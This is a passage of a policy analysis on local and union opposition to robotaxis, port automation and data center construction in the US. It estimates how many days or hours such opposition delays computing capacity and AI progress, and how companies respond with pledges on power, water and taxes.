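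A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon halted driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

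The city had warned that the cars were not ready, but this did not stop Cruise. The state suspended Cruise's permits only after a serious injury, and partly because it thought the company had misled it. Waymo kept its permits, lost its main competitor and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

San Francisco had more control over land it owned, such as San Francisco International Airport, which the city runs. Waymo did not get a permit for a phased pilot there until September 2025, two years after the state approved paid rides across the city. On its streets, the city can still only object. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported new scrutiny after traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage. Two weeks after that report, the CPUC approved a further expansion. Waymo's reporting area now covers 18 counties,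 up from five, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### Boston's drivers and the state legislature

Massachusetts law does not allow driverless service, so Waymo needs a new law before it can open in Boston. The company acknowledged this in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo wants Massachusetts to legalize driverless cars*. Opponents in Boston therefore have an easier task than San Francisco had, because as long as the legislature doesn't change the law, they can keep Waymo out without getting a permit refused.

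The Teamsters (2025) went further, urging legislators to pass two bills requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle and to reject two rival bills that the union said Waymo had sponsored. Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025) describes two identical bills, apparently the ones the Teamsters opposed, that would let smaller vehicles operate without a driver and bar cities from prohibiting or regulating autonomous vehicles.

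In July 2025 the Boston city councilors Erin Murphy and Henry Santana proposed an ordinance that went about as far as a city could. It would have worked in three steps:

- No commercial autonomous vehicle could operate until an advisory committee had studied the effects on traffic and employment. The committee would include four labor organizations, among them the Teamsters and the App Drivers Union.
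- The committee would then advise the mayor on whether to allow the vehicles at all.
- If the mayor did allow them, every permit would have to require a human safety operator in the vehicle.

The last requirement would remove most of the commercial reason for a robotaxi, because the company would still have to pay someone to sit in it. A Waymo spokesperson said the proposal would ban autonomous vehicles "based entirely on vibes" (Insurance Journal, *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). At the end of October 2025 the ordinance was still in committee, and the committee's chair, Gabriela Coletta Zapata, said it needed more work before a vote (Claims Journal, 2025).

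The drivers had more influence on the governor, Maura Healey. Her administration had considered a provision in an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act, that would in effect have let companies like Waymo operate. It dropped the provision in the spring of 2026 after labor leaders met the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the reporting to the *Boston Globe*. Paley said only that hearing from labor, employers and communities was essential to shaping policy.

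The union plausibly made the difference. Healey was up for reelection, and in May the state certified the App Drivers Union, which represents nearly 70,000 drivers, as the country's first union of ride-hailing drivers. Healey celebrated with union members on the State House steps while one of them held a "Waymo Keep Out" sign. Asked about it, she mentioned public safety and weather but did not commit herself, according to MASSterList.

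Weather is a real concern in Boston, where city officials have also pointed to snow banks, double-parked cars and constant roadworks. But Waymo opened to the public in Denver, another snowy city, in September 2026. By early December, Massachusetts still had not legalized driverless service.

### Governor Hochul's withdrawn proposal

New York State also keeps driverless taxis out by requiring a trained person behind the wheel at all times, according to 6sqft's *Hochul nixes robotaxis outside NYC*. Testing in New York City requires approval from both the city and the state. In August 2025, Waymo received its first permit to test there, with a specialist in the driver's seat and no paying passengers.

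Early in 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting municipalities outside New York City opt into robotaxi pilots. The state would have set the rules and charged each company $1 million. She withdrew the proposal on February 19. Her spokesperson said "the support was not there to advance this proposal", according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, praised the decision.

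It is less clear who persuaded Hochul. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to lawmakers and labor. But Assembly Member Karines Reyes, who sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis outright, said she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss the proposal. The political strategist Jack O'Donnell was surprised that Hochul gave in so early in the budget process. Opponents also included the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, so some of the resistance had ties to a competitor. Disability advocates and some upstate business leaders questioned the withdrawal, partly because towns outside New York City have much less public transit.

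Waymo's testing permits expired about six weeks later. The company had tested eight cars in the city and reported no collisions, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. It could still have people drive the cars to collect data.

By June, *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) had credited the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions with keeping the company out. They may well have kept it out, but they were defending an existing law, which takes less support than passing a new one.

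The companies are still trying to change it. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that they spent that amount lobbying state officials in the first half of 2026. The total is a poor measure of their spending on robotaxis, because $12.7 million of it was spent by an Uber-backed group that campaigned on car insurance. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that a new Waymo-backed group began campaigning for self-driving cars on safety grounds in September. Its supporters include the former city council speaker Christine Quinn and a former state motor vehicles commissioner.

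Tesla has been driving its Cybercabs around Manhattan and Brooklyn without a permit, using cars with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the city's transportation department considers this supervised driving, which needs no approval. Tesla still cannot offer New Yorkers the driverless rides it sells in Texas, but it can gain experience driving in the city while Waymo's autonomous testing has stopped.

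### Stalled bills and a veto

Similar disputes reached three other places in the fall of 2026. Washington, D.C., has no state government above it, so its council can decide whether to allow driverless service. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, introduced a bill that drew testimony from more than 80 people and organizations at a ten-hour hearing in July. His revised version of November 9 capped each operator at 200 vehicles and set a deadline for wheelchair access. It also gave ride-hailing drivers the right to organize and bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack under federal law (Rogers 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

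Even so, the bill stalled in committee a week later amid concern about jobs and safety, Collins (2026) reported in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*. If a version does pass, approval would come on changed terms, and the drivers would have gained something that a ban would not give them.

In Illinois, a bill to create an autonomous-vehicle pilot program had also stalled by mid-November as drivers warned of job losses, though Waymo was already mapping Chicago (Shepherd, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, 2026). The Minneapolis council passed an ordinance requiring a person in every autonomous vehicle, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and the council failed to override the veto in October (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

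Robotaxi opponents have done best where a company needed a new law. In Minneapolis, they needed to pass a law themselves and have not succeeded. Data center developers face a similar difference between land where they can build by right and land that needs rezoning, except that with robotaxis the state usually has to act.

### Safety figures and their critics

In July 2026, a Hunter College research program led by Sam Schwartz, New York City's former traffic commissioner, published a report that found Waymo's cars less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. The researchers retracted it after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. Their revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer crashes causing injury and 87 percent fewer causing serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*.

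The revised result is more persuasive because it came from critics. Schwartz, a former taxi driver, is a leading skeptic of self-driving cars, and in August he and a coauthor published a novel about terrorists who hijack them. He still sees problems. One weakness is that Waymo has never run a driverless service in New York, so its figures must come from other cities, with wider streets and fewer pedestrians. That could explain some of the 87 percent gap, but probably not all of it.

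California's figures are more recent but do not include a comparison with human drivers. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor. That was down from 291 in the second quarter, although its cars drove 18 percent more miles. The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters that the CPUC has published in this format. Hubbard points out that collisions per ride also fell, so the extra miles driven empty do not explain the improvement.

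These numbers cannot show much about deaths. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California that quarter, and American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would probably have had no deaths over the same distance.

Injury rates also leave out much of what San Francisco complained about, such as cars stopping in front of fire engines or blocking intersections in a power outage, which may not involve hitting anyone. A low average also does not rule out particular failures. Federal agencies opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months that summer. Still, there is now fairly good evidence against objections based mainly on the risk of injury. That evidence does not help people who drive for a living, and they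 may lose work sooner because of it.

### Whether refusal slowed Waymo

Waymo nearly tripled the number of cities where it offers paid driverless rides in the year when Boston and New York kept it out. It served five cities in October 2025 and ten by June 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the total reached 14 in September, when the company opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

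Ridership also grew, but less evenly. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week nationally in February 2026. In September it provided about 357,000 a week in California alone, 50 percent more than a year earlier. It had planned to exceed one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. If California stayed at its September rate, Waymo would need more than 640,000 rides a week in other states to reach that target.

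Weekly robotaxi rides in California fell from about 330,000 in April to an average of 288,000 in July and August, the clearest dip in the state's figures. Hubbard links the fall to the freeway pause. It had nothing to do with a city refusing robotaxis, and a refusal would not lower the count anyway, because a city where service never started has no rides to lose.

Exclusion from New York City could be a large loss for Waymo. The city's taxis and ride-hailing apps carry more than 20 million trips a month, and a tenth of those would exceed Waymo's record month in California, which was about 1.5 million trips. But Hochul's proposal left the city out, so its withdrawal closed off only the smaller upstate markets. Waymo also had only eight test cars in the city, so it was far from carrying a tenth of the trips even if the law had allowed it.

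How much Waymo has lost depends on what limits its growth. If it is short of cars, the ones it could not use in Boston went to cities like Tampa or Nashville, and refusal changed only the order in which cities got the service. The closed cities are lost business if Waymo is instead short of customers. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though some of those miles may also have been driven to prepare for service in new areas. On that evidence, a shortage of cars does not fully explain the limit on Waymo's growth, and the closed markets are probably costing it more over time.

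Local refusal delays robotaxis for people in Boston and New York. It limits the use of robotaxis more directly than it limits the supply of computing, because a data center that moves to another county can serve the same users, but a robotaxi in Tampa cannot serve riders in Boston. The delay gives drivers in those two cities more time in their present jobs but does little to protect drivers elsewhere.

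### The dockworkers' contract

The strongest limit on automation in American transport is in the main labor contract between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the United States Maritime Alliance, the employers' group. The ILA represents dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas. The contract runs until September 30, 2030.

Automation was a central issue in contract talks between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and port employers. In June 2024 the union called off talks because a gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, processed trucks without ILA members. On October 1 about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike, the union's first coastwide strike since 1977. It ended after three days, when the employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years. The two sides postponed the automation dispute until January 2025, when they settled a week before the union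 could have struck again. In February nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract.

The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment once the two sides agree on staffing and worker protections. One example is a yard crane that stacks containers by itself but needs a remote operator to lower them onto trucks. Terminals in Virginia and New Jersey already had such cranes. Reports of the settlement described a guarantee of one added job for each new crane.

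These terms protect the number of jobs more than any particular way of working. A terminal can become more automated, but it saves less on labor by doing so, which weakens the reason to automate. Much of this equipment runs on conventional software that predates the current generation of AI. The contract matters for AI mainly because more capable systems would be subject to the same rules until 2030.

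The union's terms are harder to avoid than a town's opposition. After Tucson refused water to Project Blue, the developer could still build by changing the cooling, and a company that loses in one county can try another. But a shipping line faces the same ILA terms in Savannah, Houston and New York. It could send some cargo through the West Coast, where a different union agreed in 2008 to let employers automate and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have done so, though goods bound for the East would then usually need a long, expensive trip by rail or truck.

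The dockworkers also have more leverage in a strike than taxi drivers. Ports still need people to run them, so a strike stops the automated cranes along with everything else. If Uber drivers went on strike in San Francisco, many of their passengers could take a Waymo.

Strikes also have limits. A president can ask a court to suspend one for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. Joe Biden declined to do that in October 2024, and Donald Trump publicly took the union's side on automation that December, before returning to office. A less sympathetic president could have weakened the union's position considerably. The contract also expires in 2030. The employers can then ask for full automation again, with whatever technology exists by that time, and the union will have to win the same terms again.

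## How much computing capacity has been delayed

Estimates of how much American data center capacity has been delayed or lost differ more than tenfold. Some include every proposal that a developer announced and then dropped or postponed, while others include only projects that had land, power and a realistic opening date. Even an accurate count of proposals is a poor predictor of how many AI chips will be running next year.

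### What each count includes

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The total combines projects that developers abandoned with projects that may lose only a few months. It also depends on whether refusals last. A tracker could correctly have recorded Project Blue as blocked when Tucson voted against it in August 2025, but the developer is now building on the site.

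Dollar totals are also hard to convert into computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's campus at New Carlisle had cost $23.7 billion by December 2025, when it had about 626 MW. At that rate, $130 billion would buy about 3.4 GW. Project Blue's announced price was $3.6 billion. If that covered the full campus of 400 to 600 MW, $130 billion would buy 14 to 22 GW. The two results differ presumably because developers often leave the computers out of the price.

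The claim that half of 2026's capacity was late or canceled came from an estimate that covered delays from any cause, not just local opposition, so it cannot show how much capacity opponents delayed or blocked. The research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW of it under construction. Bloomberg used these figures on April 1 in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Other outlets then turned them into the claim that half of all data centers had been canceled, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Bloomberg may share some of the blame, since *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (TechInsights, 2026) attributes to Bloomberg headlines the claim that up to half might be delayed or canceled.

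Sightline's reasoning was sound if its data were right, because a large data center that isn't under construction by spring will rarely open by December. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis dispute the data. They found that the two largest builders alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 percent for sites that the big technology companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites that those companies rent.

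A headline on the blog Live in the Future gives an even larger number, 38 GW of "stranded" computing. That is nearly twice all the capacity that SemiAnalysis found in places with moratoriums in October 2026, so much of it must be capacity that no moratorium affected.

### An audit of individual projects

The most useful estimate is from SemiAnalysis, because its analyst Maya Barkin checked each project in the areas with moratoriums. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported the results in October. Those areas had about 21 GW of planned capacity, and Barkin expected delays to about 2.3 GW of it, at three projects. She did not count the freeze on environmental permits in Texas.

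Most of the moratoriums did not cover the project's site, did not affect a permit it needed, or were not in force when they could have delayed it. Birmingham's pause similarly did not affect Nebius. Some projects, for instance, won't need the affected approval until after the pause expires.

The earlier September version of the audit found about 1.5 GW at risk out of roughly 20 GW, according to Barkin and colleagues. The increase of about half in one month might mean that restrictions had begun to reach more advanced projects, but so few projects were involved that the addition of a single one could explain it.

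| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | 75 projects, about $130 billion | Projects that opposition blocked or delayed |
| Sightline Climate, cited by Knuhtsen and colleagues | About 7 of 12 GW | Capacity expected in 2026 but not yet under construction, whatever the reason |
| Barkin and colleagues, September 2026 | About 1.5 of 20 GW | Capacity under local restrictions that was likely to be late |
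| October 2026 audit, reported by Tom's Hardware | About 2.3 of 21 GW | The same, without the Texas permit freeze |

Both Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis charge for their project-level data, which makes their totals hard to check. Data Center Watch sells reports on opposition, so it benefits if opposition looks important. SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model* to large data center companies, chip suppliers and investors, and has a reputation to protect as a forecaster of rapid growth. These incentives don't mean the numbers are wrong. The October audit's approach is better suited to measuring lost computing, since it considers what each project needs and when.

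However, the SemiAnalysis model may leave out some real projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed Maine's vetoed moratorium partly because the state had less than 5 MW planned. But the moratorium applied only to data centers of more than 20 MW, and Governor Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in Jay. That project must therefore have been larger than everything SemiAnalysis counted in the state. It could have been too uncertain to include in a forecast, but a ban that stops uncertain projects may still have some effect later.

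New York is a similar case. *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) describes a pause that began when the state had few data centers. The five proposals that drew attention there total about 1.6 GW, but several were still at an early stage. Losing them would remove a lot of proposed capacity but would change a forecast for 2027 only slightly.

### Projects that existed mainly on paper

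Companies can announce data centers with little preparation. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress in satellite images, and little on the company's website except a "Contact Us" button. APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and a customer. Anyone who uses both dates in a forecast will later count more than 300 MW as delayed, although neither company was ever close to delivering that capacity.

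A real project can also distort the totals. Cloudburst planned 1.2 GW in San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026, but some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW for that year. The company broke ground in November 2025 and had county approval by April 2026, so its first building may be only somewhat late. Those estimates would still show a shortfall of 1.2 GW, 24 times the building's planned capacity.

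Requests for grid power have the same problem on a larger scale. Of the more than 410 GW of requests pending with the Texas grid operator in April 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues classified 311 GW as "phantom" demand. Nationally, requests from large users exceeded 1,000 GW. Speculative filings slowed after a Texas law began requiring developers to show control of a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. A tracker could count many of the missing requests as cancellations, even though they never represented a data center that someone could build.

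Some requests are effectively duplicates because large companies reserve land in several places and develop only some of it. They often withdraw a proposal before a vote so that opponents elsewhere cannot cite a rejection, then apply in a friendlier county or submit a changed design. If a company considers three sites for one data center and residents defeat two of them, a local tracker can correctly list two victories even though the company still builds the data center.

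Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as reasonably firm once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. This filter is sensible for judging effects over the next year or two. It is less suitable for judging long-term effects because it excludes projects at an early stage, when opponents usually have the best chance of stopping them.

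### The New Mexico campus that missed its date

Opposition can also delay projects in places without a moratorium, and the October audit would not count those delays. The clearest example is Project Jupiter, a campus that STACK Infrastructure and Oracle are developing in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. It is part of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the campus to first have power in 2029.

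The campus was to run on two gas-fired power plants of its own. The developers applied for a separate air permit for each, with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 250 tons at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments and learning that the applicant planned to change its filings, they postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. In late April Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

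The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. In March, New Mexico's State Land Office had refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land, and environmental groups intervened in the federal review. The pipeline company also lacked a required clearance from the state's historic preservation office. When it missed a May deadline to get the clearance, federal regulators required a full review instead of the fast approval the company had sought.

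The delay can't all be attributed to opponents, because the companies chose a power supply that needed difficult permits and promised a date before they had either the permits or a pipeline. But Knuhtsen and colleagues, who are generally skeptical that opposition matters, say organized opposition slowed every step.

This case may involve nearly as much capacity as the 2.3 GW total in the October audit. The pipeline was to carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units). At about seven dekatherms per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for fuel cells, that is enough for roughly 2.4 GW of generation, or 1.7 to 2 GW of computers after cooling and other overhead. The campus would have opened in phases, so much of this capacity was probably not due in 2027. Still, the audit's total seems too low an estimate of all the capacity that opposition has delayed.

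### Shortages of power, equipment and money

Most delayed data centers are late for reasons other than local opposition. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported in August that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were. The Information similarly found that capacity was coming online much more slowly than announcements had suggested. In several American metropolitan areas, a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years. Some manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment have sold their main products three to four years ahead, and one type of bushing, a small transformer part, takes three to five years to arrive.

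Nebius's campus in New Jersey shows how such delays happen without anyone objecting. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, promised the first 50 MW in about four months. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building. Satellite images suggest that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026. That was still fast for the industry, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual construction time for a very large data center at one to three years.

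Equipment shortages also limit the effect of a refusal. When a developer gives up its place in a three-year queue for transformers, the manufacturer offers that place to the next buyer. The refusal changes which data center gets the transformers, but not how many data centers the industry can equip.

Capital became a more visible limit in the fall of 2026. The stock market lost about $3 trillion in November, according to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, and others said that investors feared a regulatory crackdown on AI. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks were already falling before the election. On October 14, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion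 in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 17 percent soon afterward but recovered somewhat in November.

The earlier losses are good evidence that investors had other worries, but they don't rule out the election as an additional cause. It may never be possible to separate the two completely. If a bank refuses to finance a Texas project because the next governor might freeze its permits, the project will appear to have failed for lack of money.

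Opponents may also get too much credit for cancellations. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky's suggestion that the backlash might save AI companies "from themselves" by stopping them from building more than they can use. If that is right, some of the data centers that residents defeat would have lost their financing a year later anyway.

### Why 2028 is less certain than 2027

Most of the American capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. Barkin and colleagues estimate that this is true of about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW expected in the 20 largest states. The firm's national forecast is about 38 GW. Even a new moratorium with no exemptions for pending applications would usually come too late to stop these sites.

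*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total through 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter guessed about 25 GW. That looks too low, because 40 campuses account for more than 24 GW due in 2027, and most of them are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment in place. Gerstner would be right only if hundreds of smaller or less advanced sites added almost nothing.

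The article is inconsistent about the value of data center leases signed in 2026, giving $1.3 trillion in its subtitle and slightly under $1 trillion in its text. The construction evidence is more persuasive than either total, because a tenant can run into financial trouble after signing a binding lease.

Barkin and colleagues expect another 62.2 GW in the United States in 2028, most of it not yet started. Thirteen states account for 43.5 GW of this, or 70 percent, and ten of them elected a governor in November. Before the vote, the firm calculated that if the most restrictive candidate won every race, about 30 GW of the 2028 capacity would be in states whose governor favored a pause. If the least restrictive candidate won every race, 5.7 GW would be in such states.

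These figures measure exposure. They include all the planned capacity in a state, although some projects will already have their permits and a new governor may not keep a campaign promise. The same caution applies to an estimate cited by MacCarthy and Klaus that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states backing a pause. When Barkin checked exposed projects individually in October, only about 11 percent of their capacity was likely to be late. That share could be higher in 2028, because a statewide permit freeze is harder to avoid than a county moratorium.

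Forecasts this far ahead also vary widely between forecasters. In April, TechInsights expected a little over 100 GW to open worldwide in the next five years. SemiAnalysis now expects the United States alone to add about 100 GW in 2027 and 2028.

### Converting lost capacity into time

Gigawatts are easier to interpret as a delay. Suppose the country adds capacity at a steady rate and loses a share *s* of one year's additions. It then reaches any later level of capacity about *s* years later than it otherwise would have:

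lag in years = capacity lost ÷ capacity added per year

At 38 GW added per year, a loss of 2.3 GW is a lag of 0.06 years, or about 22 days. If developers rebuild half of the lost capacity elsewhere in time, the lag falls to about 11 days.

The 22-day figure assumes that all 2.3 GW was due in 2027 and that nobody ever builds it. The audit described the projects as likely to be delayed, so the lag should shrink when they open. But the audit left out delays that did not involve a moratorium. Adding the whole New Mexico campus would raise the lag to about 40 days, which is too high because not all of the campus would have opened in 2027.

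The delay also depends on the pace of construction. If the country adds 62.2 GW in 2028, as forecast, losing the same 2.3 GW would delay the buildout by only 13 or 14 days. At 25 GW a year, the delay would be about 34 days. As construction speeds up, opponents therefore have to stop more capacity each year to cause the same delay.

Developers have a strong reason to build elsewhere quickly. Phillips-Robins estimates in *The Compute Coalition* that opening a year late would cost a typical 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. A company facing that loss can afford to pay more for land or power at another site, but it may still lose several months because the new site needs its own permits and equipment.

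A long freeze in Texas would delay much more capacity than the moratoriums in the audit. Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of the capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028, so each day of a freeze that stopped all construction there would set the country back about 0.3 days. The table applies this rate to the freeze that ended in November and to three possible freezes under Governor-elect Hinojosa.

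| Freeze in Texas | Length | Lag if all projects stop | Lag if half stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21 to November 16, 2026 | 8 weeks | 17 days | 8 days |
| January 19 to May 31, 2027 | 19 weeks | 40 days | 20 days |
| January 19 to September 1, 2027 | 32 weeks | 68 days | 34 days |
| One full year | 52 weeks | 110 days | 55 days |

The column for a complete stop shows upper limits, because a permit freeze does not normally halt a site that already has its permits. The freeze that ended in November therefore probably caused much less than 17 days of delay.

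If the states that back a pause hold 41 percent of the planned capacity, and all of them stopped every project for a year, the lag would be about five months. No state has yet stopped all its projects, including those under construction.

### Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Andy Masley, a blogger who often challenges claims about the environmental effects of data centers, reports the estimate but doesn't show how Narayanan calculated it. Narayanan assumes that developers would build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, so Masley thinks even a few hours is too high.

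The lag formula gives one way to reconstruct the estimate of 5 or 10 hours. An average state would have one-fiftieth of the country's capacity additions, so a complete one-year ban there would set American capacity back by about 175 hours. The United States accounts for roughly three-quarters of the world's expected additions in 2027, which reduces the global lag to about 133 hours. To match the estimate, the lag in capacity would have to be 13 to 27 times as long as the resulting delay in AI progress, so a one-week lag in computing would delay better models by only about 6 to 13 hours.

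Narayanan could also have started with a state that has few data centers. If the country were due to add 38 GW in a year, losing one state's 22 to 43 MW would set national capacity back by 5 to 10 hours, with no further reduction to the estimate. That might be about right for Maine.

Neither version of the estimate works for Texas. A complete ban there for a year would delay American capacity by about 110 days, or more than 2,600 hours. For AI progress to be delayed by only 10 hours, the delay to progress would have to be over 260 times smaller than the delay to capacity, which seems implausible. The estimate is reasonable for a typical state, but not for the few states where most of the new capacity is going.

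### From computing capacity to better models

Slower data center construction delays computing capacity only if buildings are the main shortage. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect that memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If companies have more finished buildings than chips, blocking one more building makes little difference, because its chips can go into another. But the forecast also assumes that construction speeds up a great deal, so a serious freeze on data centers in Texas could make buildings scarce again.

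To slow AI development, a shortage of computing must also leave less of it for producing new models. Masley argues that restrictions make AI slower, more expensive and less available to the public while leaving most training unaffected. MacCarthy and Klaus expect the shortage to reduce training instead. They think OpenAI and Anthropic spend so much on training mainly because each fears falling behind the other. If computing becomes more expensive for both, each can worry less about what its rival will train, and both can use more of their chips to serve customers, who bring in the revenue.

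Masley's view fits the companies' behavior better so far. Anthropic said that renting Colossus 1 would let it raise customers' usage limits, which suggests that it had been rationing use while it kept developing models. According to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with Eliahou Ontiveros, training still took most of the power used for AI in January 2026 and was growing about as fast as inference. MacCarthy and Klaus could still be right about a longer shortage, especially if investors start to demand profits. But a company takes a large risk if it cuts back on training when its rivals don't, so the change they describe probably requires companies to cut back at about the same time.

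The location of training is another reason to doubt that local refusals have slowed it. Masley estimates that the most advanced models come from about a dozen campuses and says he knows of none that a local block has stopped. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name three sites behind recent leading models: Crusoe's in Abilene, Texas, Amazon's in Indiana and Microsoft's in Georgia. Since these are already running, a moratorium on new applications would at most affect their expansion.

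Masley's point is weaker for the next group of campuses. There are only a dozen, so a delay to one could matter more than its share of national capacity suggests. Project Jupiter is part of OpenAI's main building program, and opposition has already contributed to a delay of perhaps two years there. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have trained models at that campus, and it has others. But a developer that planned its next large training run around one delayed site might have to wait, use a smaller cluster or split the run across several sites.

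Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing chips, because they let a company train an equally capable model with less computing. Ordinary improvements in software could completely hide a lag of 22 days. They could not compensate as easily for a shortage lasting years, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that also need computing.

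## How companies and national governments respond

A developer facing a year of local opposition can afford to give up a lot to avoid it. The table shows Phillips-Robins's estimates of what several setbacks would cost a typical 100 MW American data center over its life. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions.

| Setback | Cost over the data center's life |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | About $550 million |
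| Paying twice as much for electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | About $178 million |

On these figures, a company that gave up its tax breaks in order to open eight months sooner would come out ahead.

### Pledges on bills, water and taxes

On January 13, 2026, Microsoft made the most detailed early offer in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*. The company promised to ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It also promised to pay full local property taxes and to return more water to local water districts than it withdraws from them. It called asking the public to bear AI's electricity costs "unfair and politically unrealistic".

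The promises cover data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so they exclude capacity it rents, such as at Nebius's campus in New Jersey. The tax promise covers local property taxes, not the state sales tax exemptions that many data centers receive. Microsoft also aims to improve the water efficiency of its own data centers by 40 percent by 2030. If it doubled its computing in that time, it would still use about 20 percent more water.

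*Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that such commitments are voluntary and that communities can't effectively verify them. This is slightly overstated, since state regulators approve electricity rates and residents can usually find out whether a company asked their council for a tax break. But the criticism is fair for water, because Microsoft promised figures for each region, and a town can't work out from a regional total how much its own data center uses. A town also can't enforce any of these promises unless Microsoft puts them in a contract.

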